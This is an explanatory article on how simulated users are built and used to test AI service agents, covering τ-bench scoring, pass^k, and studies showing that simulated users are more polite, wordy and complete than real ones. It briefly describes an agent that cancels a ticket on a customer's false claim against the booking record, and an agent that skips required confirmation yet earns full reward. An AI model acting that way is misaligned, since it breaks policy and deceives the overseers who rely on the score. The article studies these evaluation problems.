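# Simulated users in the evaluation of AI agents: how their wording differs from real users' and what that does to measured alignment

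## What is a simulated user, and what does it help to measure?

A simulated user is an artificial character that takes the human side of a conversation with an AI system. A computer program called a user simulator writes the character's messages. Today the simulator is usually a large language model with a prompt that describes a person and what that person wants, such as a customer with a faulty kettle or a traveller on a budget. Researchers use simulated users to test AI systems, and increasingly to train them, on tasks that require input from a user. In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) set the ambitious goal of a full simulator, which would reproduce every action that a specific user might take while attempting a specific task on a specific system.

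The systems tested here are agents, which are language models that act through tools on a user's behalf. An agent might search a catalogue, change a database entry or run code, and it chooses its next step based on the result. Many early tests gave the agent the whole task in one opening instruction, but users seldom do this in service work. A customer who wants to change a flight may not have said which flight, or what she would accept if the fare rules forbid a change, and the agent has to find out. It also has to get her consent before spending her money. To test whether an agent does these things, researchers need a conversation partner who knows the answers and gives them when the agent asks.

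### One conversation in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) was the model for many later tests of this kind. Its name stands for "Tool-Agent-User". The benchmark, built at the company Sierra, has 115 customer service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The shop and the airline each have an invented database of customers and their orders or bookings. One complete run of a task is called an episode.

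In the conference version of the paper, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with an airline episode. It starts from a goal, a short text that only the simulator receives. The simulator plays a customer with the user name mia_li_2017, who wants to change the destination of her most recent reservation from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the same day. If the airline cannot change the booking, she wants the agent to cancel it and book a new one. The text then describes her manner: "You are concise."

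Simulators of this type usually get standing rules for playing any customer, along with the goal. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark with the same kind of simulator, prints its rules in full. The model must write one message at a time and must not add details that are missing from the scenario. It must paraphrase the scenario, since a customer would not recite it, and withhold each piece of information until the agent asks for it.

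The agent has a policy and tools for looking up customers and for booking, changing and cancelling reservations. In this episode, the policy gives the time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024 and forbids modifying basic economy tickets at any time or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. The agent never sees the goal, and the simulator sees the agent's messages but not its interactions with the database.

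The simulated user begins by asking only to change a flight. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier. Under the policy, a basic economy ticket can't be changed, but one booked this recently can be cancelled. The agent explains this and offers to cancel and rebook. The simulated user agrees to the cancellation, the agent calls the cancellation tool, and the reservation's status in the database changes. To reach this point, the agent had to combine information from the database, two rules from the policy and a decision that only the customer could make. The episode continues until the simulated user writes a fixed marker that ends the conversation.

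### From the conversation to a score

A program grades each episode by comparing the final database with the correct one, which the task's author defined in advance by writing down the changes the agent should make. A task from the shop shows how strict the comparison is. The customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. Shop policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. The correct answer is a single database change, the return of the bottle with the refund to a particular credit card, and the agent's messages must also include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

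Yao and colleagues write the reward for an episode as

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where the first factor is 1 if the final database matches the stored one exactly, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise the factor is 0. An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one of the amounts therefore gets nothing. It may look things up as often as it likes, since reading leaves the database unchanged, and it may phrase its messages as it pleases. The rule has a known gap. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking Mei Davis to confirm has broken the shop's policy, and can still collect a reward of 1.

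This kind of grading works only if the goal allows only one correct outcome. If the goal had not specified the refund method, the simulator might have chosen the credit card in one run and something else in the next, and an agent that made no mistakes would have failed the second run.

Even with a fixed goal, no two runs read alike, because both language models pick their words partly at random. Yao and colleagues turned this into a measure of reliability, pass^k ("pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. With c successes in n runs, the estimate for one task is

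$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight has a pass^1 of 0.75. Its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. For a company that handles the same request thousands of times, the second number may well be the more informative one.

In the successor benchmark, *$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user can act as well as talk. The benchmark adds telephone support tasks in which the simulator operates a mock phone. When the agent suggests turning off airplane mode, the simulator has a tool that does so. At the end, a program checks the condition of the phone, for instance whether it has service. The simulated user can therefore base its reports on the state of the mock phone instead of inventing them.

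### The simulator's two jobs

In τ-bench, the simulator only converses, and scoring follows a fixed rule. Other researchers also ask a language model what the user would have thought of the service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates writing the user's turns from rating the agent. The rating uses a questionnaire like those that follow a help-desk call. It covers whether the agent completed the task, whether it asked too many questions, how much effort the answers took, and whether the customer would use the agent again. People and language models can both fill it in, so their ratings can be compared directly.

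A model may be good at writing a user's messages and poor at rating the agent, or the reverse, and the two kinds of error affect the score differently. An unnatural message changes what the agent does next and therefore the rest of the conversation, while an overgenerous rating changes only the verdict. Benchmarks that score by rule, such as τ-bench, avoid rating errors but are still fully exposed to the effects of unnatural messages.

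### From hand-written rules to language models

User simulation predates the current generation of chatbots, and *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from dialogue research going back to 1997. Early simulators followed hand-written rules or simple probabilities. For example, if the system asked for a destination, the simulator sent the one named in its goal. A researcher could inspect and adjust every rule, but the simulated user could choose only from a short list of moves. Simulators trained on records of real behaviour captured subtler patterns, but they needed large amounts of data and were hard to interpret. Language models are not limited to a fixed list of moves and can answer questions that no programmer foresaw. Researchers can also create a new customer by writing a paragraph of description instead of new code. Balog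 and Zhai also note that the models invent behaviour and are hard to keep within the limits of a human mind.

Developers accept these faults mainly because using human participants is slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks, with each task run three times. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran seven language models as simulated users for only $0.006 to $0.18 per conversation.

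Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of service agents in several domains, runs on fixed data without human involvement, so a developer can put each new version of an agent through the same tasks. The comparison is fair only if the simulator also stays the same, and sometimes it changes. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, includes an "optimized" simulator prompt for the telephone tasks of τ²-bench. One of its rules forbids the simulated user from ending the call as a transfer to a human before the agent has announced the transfer. The change looks sensible, but it means that two published scores on the same tasks may come from different simulated users.

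The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high rewards. *MUA-RL* (2025) uses a simulated user in these attempts. Jain and Sandhu calculate that for 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, or 64,000 conversations, the simulator's side would cost about $1,100 with one inexpensive model. Using human participants would be impractical at that volume. The agent learns from its conversations with the simulator, including any habits the simulator has.

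### Two senses of alignment

Researchers mean rather different things when they say a test measures "alignment". User alignment is the degree to which an agent's result satisfies the preferences of the person it serves. In a typical case from *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a mobile phone, the user wants to pay a friend back for concert tickets. The friend's name, Theo Nguyen, and the sum, $85, appear only in the simulator's private notes, and the simulator reveals each only when the agent asks for it. The agent serves its user if it asks for both and sends $85 to Theo, but not if it picks a likely name from the payment history, even if the transfer goes through smoothly. UserBench, a similar benchmark, tests user alignment with simulated travellers who only hint at what they want.

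Conduct alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as intended in matters such as honesty, refusal of harmful requests and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. If the basic economy ticket in the airline episode had been 30 hours old, but the customer insisted she had bought it that morning, an agent that took her word over the booking record and cancelled the ticket would have given her what she wanted and still behaved badly. An agent can therefore score high on one kind of alignment and low on the other. The simulated user also has a different role in each test. In the payment task it holds information that the agent must draw out, while in the ticket dispute it applies pressure that the agent must withstand. If it politely accepts the first refusal, it barely tests the agent's conduct.

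### Two openings for one goal

In an invented example of how wording could affect a score, the goal is to find a couple a quiet hotel room in Lisbon from 12 to 15 May, for at most €140 a night and with free cancellation. One simulated user begins: "Hello! I'm looking for a hotel in Lisbon for two adults from 12 to 15 May. We'd like a quiet room, our budget is €140 per night, and free cancellation is essential. Thank you so much for your help!" A more lifelike one begins: "hi need a hotel in lisbon, 2 of us, mid may".

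Suppose one agent searches at once with whatever information it has and books the best match, while another asks about anything missing before it books. After the long opening, both reserve a suitable room, and they may tie exactly if the benchmark rewards short conversations. After the short opening, the first agent has to guess the dates, the budget and other details, and may well leave the couple with a room over a tram line and a booking they cannot cancel. The goal and the correct booking are the same in both cases, but only the short opening shows that the first agent does not ask for missing information.

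## How does the wording of simulated users differ from that of real users?

Test conversations show the same contrast as the two invented Lisbon messages. In one τ-bench task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for his name and ZIP code. A person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, playing the same customer, gave these details in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order ID. The person took eight turns to get through the task, and the model took three.

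Zhou and colleagues chose these two conversations because the pair shows the pattern well, so their count of how people and models wrote across the whole benchmark is better evidence.

### The same tasks with people and with language models

Zhou and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulator with people and left the rest of the test unchanged. They recruited 451 US residents aged 18 to 80 through Prolific, a website that finds participants for paid studies. Each participant read the goal in a panel beside a chat window, played the customer it described, ended the conversation with a stop command and filled in the survey. Each task was run three times, with a separate batch of participants each time, for 495 conversations in all, so the researchers could also compare people with people. Because no two groups write exactly alike, the agreement between batches shows how closely a very good simulator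 could match real users.

Then 31 language models played the same customers. Eighteen were proprietary, nine were open, and the other four were fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation, whether a person or a model played the customer.

A program then counted a user's turn as short if it had three words or fewer, such as a bare "yes" or a surname, and as polite if it contained a word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry". Of the turns that people wrote, 29.0% were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's.

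On other features, the models differed from people in opposite directions. People hedged, with phrases like "maybe" or "not sure", in 7.3% of their turns. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6%, but UserLM-8b, a small model trained on real users' messages, hedged in 3.0%. UserLM-8b used expressions of certainty such as "definitely" in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people. It averaged 4.8 identifiers (order numbers, email addresses and similar strings) per turn, while people averaged 2.6.

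The simulated customers also reacted differently when something went wrong. In one airline task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the conversation turned to the wrong booking. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. The customer played by GPT-4o apologised, said it didn't know which booking was right, and asked the agent to add three bags to the wrong one anyway. Across the benchmark, 19.1% of GPT-4o's turns contained a phrase that suggests a change of plan, such as "on second thought", compared with 8.4% of people's turns. Simulators also used less accusatory language.

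### Turning the differences into a score

To compare many features at once, Zhou and colleagues convert each one into a Sørensen–Dice coefficient, or Dice score. If a feature has the value M for the model and H for people, the score is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

A score of 100 means that the two values are equal. For short turns, GPT-4o gets 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) × 100, or about 7. For politeness it gets 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. (The published scores are averages of separate comparisons with the three batches, so they can differ slightly from a calculation with the overall figures.)

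The formula depends only on the ratio of the two values. GPT-4o's hedging rate is twice the human rate, which gives a score of 67, and a model that hedged in 1.0% of turns where people hedged in 0.5% would get the same score. A rare behaviour can therefore lower a model's average even if the difference would be hard to notice in conversation. The score also depends on what the program counts. If it had counted turns of more than three words, the same conversations would have given 99.0% for GPT-4o and 71.0% for people, and a score of about 84 instead of 7. The score doesn't show whether the model's rate is too high or too low, so it makes sense to read it with the underlying rates.

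When the scores are averaged over groups of related features, the models fall furthest short in communication style, which includes length and politeness. The human batches matched each other at 87.4 in this group, while the best simulator, Qwen3-235B, reached 60.8 and GPT-4o only 31.5. The best models came much closer to people in the other three groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88.9 for how it gave information (people scored 97.9), GPT-5-mini scored 83.1 for clarification (people 88.0), and GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 for reactions to errors (people 93.5). No model led in more than one group, and generally more capable models did not reliably write more like customers. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 32.6 for style, about the same as the older GPT-4o.

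### How far to trust the counts

Word lists and regular expressions (search patterns for text) are a crude way to measure manner. One participant wrote "No, sorry, that's the wrong reservation", which contains a listed politeness word but is hardly polite. Another opened by asking for the same luggage set "just in red instead". "Instead" is on the list of phrases that suggest a change of plan, but nothing had gone wrong at that point. The program searched every user turn for such phrases without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake, so the 19.1% figure is weak evidence of how GPT-4o responds to errors in particular.

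The finding on style has better support because Zhou and colleagues also ran a classifier trained to recognise formal writing, which doesn't rely on their word lists. It labelled 70% of the turns from a simulator with the standard prompt as formal, compared with 52% of people's turns.

The human data also has limits. A paid participant returning an imaginary air purifier has no money at stake and can copy details from the panel on the screen, so real customers may well be angrier or vaguer. The researchers also had GPT-5 screen the conversations for careless role-play and kept only those that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one researcher had judged acceptable. If it rejected curt participants more often than chatty ones, the true share of short turns would be above 29%.

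### Do other studies find the same differences?

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found much larger differences on tasks that leave the user more freedom. Users asked an AI assistant to help plan a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of learning. The 146 human participants first described their habits and tastes in a profile, then held 2,124 conversations. Language models simulating users held 1,856 conversations using 85 invented profiles.

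The simulated users wrote about 178 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn and the people about 37, although the people took slightly more turns, 4.4 compared with 3.8. GPT-4o, which labelled the conversations, classed 99.84% of the simulated users as polite but only 4.71% of the people, most of whom it classed as neutral. Simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.62% of conversations, compared with 25.05% for people, who gave no feedback in most of theirs. Simulated users promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.58% of conversations, and people in 13.61%. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 conversations by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o's politeness labels 99.5% of the time and with its other labels at least 89% of the time.

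These politeness figures are shares of conversations, while those of Zhou and colleagues are shares of turns, so the two can't be compared directly. One warm goodbye may be enough for a whole conversation to count as polite. The two sides of the experiment also differed in more than the type of user. People talked to assistants from several model families and had 79 task descriptions, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models and had 22. These differences might explain a few percentage points, but hardly a gap between 5% and nearly 100%.

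The two kinds of user behaved alike in some respects. For example, 94% of the real users and 84% of the simulated users asked for a broad plan first and then went into the details of particular parts. The exception was the gift task, where more than half of the simulated users never asked for details of the gift they had chosen.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) returned to τ-bench with a wider range of people, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Participants worked through shop tasks drawn from a set of 18. The researchers defined nine groups by country and, within the United States, by dialect and age, and recruited about 40 people for most of them. GPT-4o was the agent in every conversation and also played the simulated customers.

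Politeness markers appeared in 39.2% of the turns simulated by GPT-4o and 19.9% of the human turns. The human groups ranged from 15.6%, for young speakers of Standard American English, to 24.0%, for speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. GPT-4o's rate was well above that of every group, so cultural differences among these speakers would not explain it. Questions appeared in 18.8% of GPT-4o's turns, about twice the human rate of 9.8%.

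GPT-4o's messages were not unusually long, however. They averaged 13.4 words per turn, and the human groups averaged between 11.2 and 14.8. The finding that people write short turns 29 times as often as GPT-4o could still be true of the same conversations, because average length doesn't show how many turns are short. For example, four one-word answers and one 61-word message average 13 words, as do five 13-word messages. The two results also came from different agents, tasks and participants, which may explain part of the apparent conflict.

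### A wrong average and missing variety

A simulator can therefore have the wrong average, as when it says "thank you" three times as often as customers do, or have the right average but lack variety. Suppose half of a shop's customers write three-word messages and the other half write 23-word messages. A simulator that always writes 13 words matches their average, but an agent tested with it never receives messages as short or as long as the real ones. Most of the Dice scores described above compare averages or overall rates. One exception measures how much the length of a user's messages varies within a conversation, but it doesn't show whether simulated customers differ from one another as real ones do.

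It is fairer to judge simulated users by the variety of their messages than by how well they predict what a particular person will write next, because people can't predict that well either. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gave nine language models the start of 2,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had them write the user's next message, using 46 different prompts. On 21 measures of language, the models' messages resembled the real ones only weakly. Twelve people who tried the same task matched the original users' grammar better than the models did, but did no better on vocabulary, meaning or style. The choice of prompt affected the results more than the choice of model, which made little difference.

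Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared real and simulated users as whole populations. They had a language model extract the user's goal from each of 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Then 24 simulators pursued the same goals in conversations with a new assistant.

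Next, a language model described how the user behaved in each real and simulated conversation. The description covered how users made requests, responded to answers, supplied background and expressed themselves. It also classified each message by its function, such as giving information or confirming something. Another model converted every description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers, and a clustering program used these numbers to sort the descriptions into 500 groups. One group might describe users who give curt orders, and another users who thank the assistant after every answer.

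If P(c) is the share of real conversations that fall into group c and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, the difference between the two populations is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

where M(c) is the average of P(c) and Q(c). The divergence is zero if real and simulated users are spread over the groups in the same way. It grows when simulated users crowd into groups where real users are rare, which the researchers call low precision. It also grows when simulated users are missing from groups where real users are common, which they call low recall.

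As a baseline, Mehri and colleagues compared real users with other real users who had similar goals, and got 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulators scored about 0.25 for coding. For writing, UserLM-8b did best at 0.41, but its developers had trained it on WildChat, so it may have learned from some of the same conversations. The best model without such training, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.47. A simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones in 91% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the simulator.

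The simulators often resembled one another more than they resembled people. The divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons between two simulators. Testing an agent with several simulators therefore adds less variety than one would expect from the number of models, especially if the simulators come from the same family.

The groups also show which kinds of user are missing. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a proposed solution or ask for an alternative, but it rarely produced the terse, businesslike users who only give orders. Instead, it produced users who greet the assistant, thank it enthusiastically and say goodbye. Its simulated users are too friendly on average partly because so few of them are terse.

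The method depends on a language model's descriptions, but people can also see the differences between the groups. Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one group and the third from another. The participants picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A harder problem is that the real users had talked to older OpenAI models and the simulated users to a recent Qwen model. Some of the gap may come from this difference in assistants, but not all of it can, because the 24 simulators shared the same assistant and their scores still ranged from 0.25 to 0.61 on coding.

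Simulated users of a Chinese video platform showed a similar loss of variety. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three months of activity from 200 users of Kuaishou, including their purchases and messages to customer service. They gave language models each person's history and asked them to predict what that person did next. The models predicted too much activity and politeness, and had trouble imitating dissatisfied customers. The real users' behaviour differed clearly from person to person, while the simulated users' behaviour overlapped and tended to resemble that of one cheerful, average person.

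Adjusting a simulator's average wording doesn't necessarily restore the variety of real users' messages. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) tested a search assistant and found that a simulator with an ordinary prompt wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random simulated message as more artificial than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.88 with the ordinary prompt. Prompts with instructions to be brief or examples of real messages changed the length and politeness, but none brought the AUC below 0.85.

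### Which differences depend on the simulator?

Simulated users are too polite and approving in nearly all of these comparisons, across shopping, travel planning and coding and with models from several companies. They give too much information at once in almost as many. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) had GPT-5 reconstruct the user's last message, which had been removed, in 998 WildChat conversations. A language model judged the real messages more typical of users than GPT-5's on every dimension, with the widest gap in the pacing of information.

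Simulated users may often be polite, but politeness may not be the main sign that they are simulated. *TRACER* (2026) analyses why simulated customers failed to pass for human in customer service dialogues. With Gemini and Doubao models, overloaded messages were a reason in 78% to 87% of cases. Excessive politeness was a reason in at most 14% of cases for any model tested. Judges also noticed the absence of the typos, filler words and unfinished sentences that real customers produce.

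Some simulators write far more than others. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran seven simulators on the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 fields, from nutrition to songwriting. The real users wrote 150 words per conversation. Gemma 3 wrote 309 with a generic prompt and 412 when the prompt described a person suited to the task. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 with the generic prompt and 2,102 with the description. UserLM wrote only 90 words, partly because the software around it rejected messages of fewer than 3 or more than 25 words.

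The rate of mistakes also varies by model. A grammar checker measured an error rate of 9.17 for the real users. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 scored between 2 and 3, which fits the complaint that simulated users make too few mistakes. GPT-5.2 with the generic prompt scored 9.91, slightly above the human rate. A tester who checked only spelling and grammar might have judged it the most lifelike of the prompted models, even though its messages were much too long.

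The newest models differ most in how they handle disagreement, and some now push back at times when simulating users. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a claim by the user, then had several models write the user's next message. A language model judged whether each message, real or simulated, disputed the assistant's answer or insisted on the user's own position.

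| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Most of these models push back more than people do, unlike the accommodating customers in τ-bench. The settings also differ, since these models are newer and were continuing a real person's conversation instead of playing a customer from a written goal. The last column shows whether the simulated user responds to being contradicted, which the overall level of pushback can't show. Claude Sonnet 5.5 argues far too often, but like a real user it argues more when the assistant disagrees with it. GPT-6 Luna is closer to the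 human level when the assistant disagrees, but it objects just as often when the assistant agrees with it.

Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, so the figures for Claude are less certain than those for the GPT models. The comparison also leaves out people who stopped writing. Some of them may have left because the assistant contradicted them, and simulated users seldom leave for that reason.

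GPT-6 Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time when the assistant endorsed a claim that a language model judged correct, and 58.1% of the time when the claim was judged incorrect. Real users pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, writing as the same user, explained why it was wrong.

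## Why are synthetic goals so long and complete, and what does that change?

In *UserBench*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier benchmarks, including τ-bench, because programs generate many of their conversations, often with "overly lengthy and unnatural goal formulations". They don't measure this, and they could mean either the goal, which only the simulator reads, or the opening message, which the agent reads. A long goal gives the agent no advantage if the simulator reveals it piece by piece. The problem is front-loading, when the simulator's opening messages contain requirements that a real user would mention later or only when asked.

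### How large is the difference?

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) split each of 2,000 goals from real WildChat conversations into one to seven sub-goals, or separate pieces of information. In conversations of up to six turns, real users had conveyed 56% of their sub-goals by the end of the first message, while two prompted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had conveyed 70% to 77%. Real users needed a median of 34 words per sub-goal, and the six prompted models needed between 77 and 190. The 56% figure is probably too low for users in general, because the study left out conversations with only one user message, and some people do say everything at once.

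The gap is wider in customer service. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares 4,000 real conversations with 1,000 simulated ones for the same agents. Real customers wrote a median of 19 words, and simulated customers wrote 111. The simulated conversations had twice as many turns, which isn't enough to explain why they had nearly six times as many words.

Goals in coding benchmarks differ from real users' requests more in completeness than in length. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares 718 opening requests from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two tests in which an agent repairs or extends existing software. Of the real requests, 88% stated a problem and added at most some incidental information, such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were that sparse. Length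 differed less, with real requests averaging 1,427 characters and four coding benchmarks averaging between 1,672 and 2,776. People wrote many of these benchmark texts too, as bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, so language models can't be the only reason test goals are so complete.

### From a list of constraints to an overlong message

The first reason synthetic goals are so long and complete is that each task needs a checkable answer. As the refund in Mei Davis's task showed, a gap in the goal can make a faultless agent fail, so the task writer includes every constraint. SWE-bench Verified deals with the same problem by excluding reports that were too vague to solve. In UserBench, an option counts as correct only if it satisfies all the traveller's preferences, so every preference must be recorded before the conversation begins.

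Next, a language model turns the constraints into prose. In UserBench, software picks a random combination of preferences, and GPT-4o writes them all into a description of the ideal trip. UserBench hides this description from the agent, and its simulated traveller begins with only the basic details. In a benchmark without such a mechanism, the simulator has the whole description and can easily pass it on. A model also has little reason to be brief. Liu and colleagues, who compared seven simulators on real chatbot tasks, point out that communicating takes people time and energy.

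Telling the simulator not to recite its goal doesn't stop it from front-loading the goal. In the study by Gul and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed a check for copying and similar faults in almost 99% of conversations, but they still front-loaded the goal in their own words. Training can make this worse, because a simulator rewarded for conveying its whole goal can earn the reward by putting everything in the first message. To discourage this, Gul and colleagues gave their simulator a vaguer version of the goal than the one they used for scoring.

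Automated quality checks may also miss the fault. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model rated simulated users higher on average than the reference dialogues (0.851 compared with 0.772). Part of the gap arose because the simulated conversations had more follow-up turns, which the rating scheme rewards. But the model also wrongly scored wordy, cooperative messages as fluent. A developer who chose the simulator with the highest rating could therefore end up with the wordiest one.

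An invented example shows the steps. The author of a test wants the agent to book a dinner and writes down these constraints, which only one restaurant in the database meets:

- a table for six on Saturday
- at 7.30 p.m. or later
- within ten minutes' walk of the station
- at most €45 a head
- a kitchen that can cater for a nut allergy

A language model merges the list into a paragraph that begins "You want to book a table for six". The simulator changes "you" to "I" and opens with this message: "Hello! I'd like to book a table for six on Saturday at 7.30 p.m. or later. The restaurant should be within ten minutes' walk of the station and cost no more than €45 per person, and one guest has a nut allergy. Thank you!" The agent can find the right restaurant with one search.

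A real organiser might begin with "table for 6 on saturday?" When the agent asks about the time and the area, she writes "730ish, near the station". She mentions the budget only because the agent suggests somewhere at €70 a head, replying "way too much, 45 tops". Then, as the agent is about to confirm another place, she adds "oh wait one of us cant eat nuts". This agent has had to ask questions, drop its first suggestion and reconsider a restaurant it had almost booked. "730ish" also leaves open whether 7.15 would do. A person could accept that ambiguity, but a program that compares the booking with a stored answer can score it only if the acceptable times are specified.

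Real openings can be just as incomplete. *MemoryForge* (2026) quotes a person who began a request with "Let's make an invite for a fire survival Groundhog Day party". The rest of the message gave the place and time, but nothing about tone or structure.

### What happens when the same information arrives in pieces?

Researchers can test how much timing matters by giving a model the same information all at once or bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) did this with 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. One is a school problem that asks when Jay will have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version first asks how long Jay will need to get ready for the snowball fight, and the other four pieces cover the fight with his sister, the rate, the target and the melting. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It picks the piece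 that best fits the conversation, rewords it and reveals no more than one per turn.

The order matters because an early answer can look complete. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that already has the rate and the target may answer 60/20 = 3 hours. But eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The model then has to abandon an answer it has already explained.

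Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times per instruction. Scores averaged 39% lower with the split instructions than with the original ones. When the models got all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with guesses and then rely on their own wrong answers.

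Revealing one piece per turn is harsher than what most users do, and Laban and Hayashi concede that it "can seem unrealistic and adversarial". They therefore cut 31 of the instructions into two to eight pieces, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already became unreliable with two. The test was otherwise lenient because the user always supplied everything the model needed and the model could keep trying until the pieces ran out. The simulator also doesn't seem to have caused the drop by losing information. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), a later study with a similar simulator, reports that 98.6% of the messages meant to carry a piece of the task did so, based on a manual check.

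Newer models do much better on easy tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models up to GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, the goal stays fixed, but the user adds missing requirements in two later turns. By the last turn the model has the whole original task, so the original answer can still be used to check its response.

| Task (% correct) | GPT 5.1, all at once | GPT 5.1, gradually | GPT 5.5, all at once | GPT 5.5, gradually |
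|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 96.0 |
| Database queries | 72.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Search | 49.0 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 46.0 |
| Software repair | 72.0 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 80.0 |

In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on split problems from the same mathematics collection. The procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the loss on simple arithmetic has clearly shrunk. On search tasks, GPT 5.5 still lost 19 points. The smaller differences are less certain. There were only 50 software tasks, so GPT 5.5's drop there amounts to three tasks. GPT 5.1 often ran out of tool calls in the software conversations, which may explain part of its larger drop.

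Users who switched to a different task midway lowered scores more in mathematics. GPT 5.5 scored 87.5% with two such switches, and 80.5% with two additions, two corrections and two switches. A simulated user who states one complete goal at the start doesn't test how a model handles any of these changes.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the method to models that look up documents before answering. Accuracy generally fell when the question was spread over a conversation, but at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. Some systems did worse once the question was reworded as a set of conversational clues, even when they received all the clues at once. Without a control like the list of pieces in the 2025 experiment, a tester could mistake this effect of rewording for an effect of timing.

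### What happens when information is missing?

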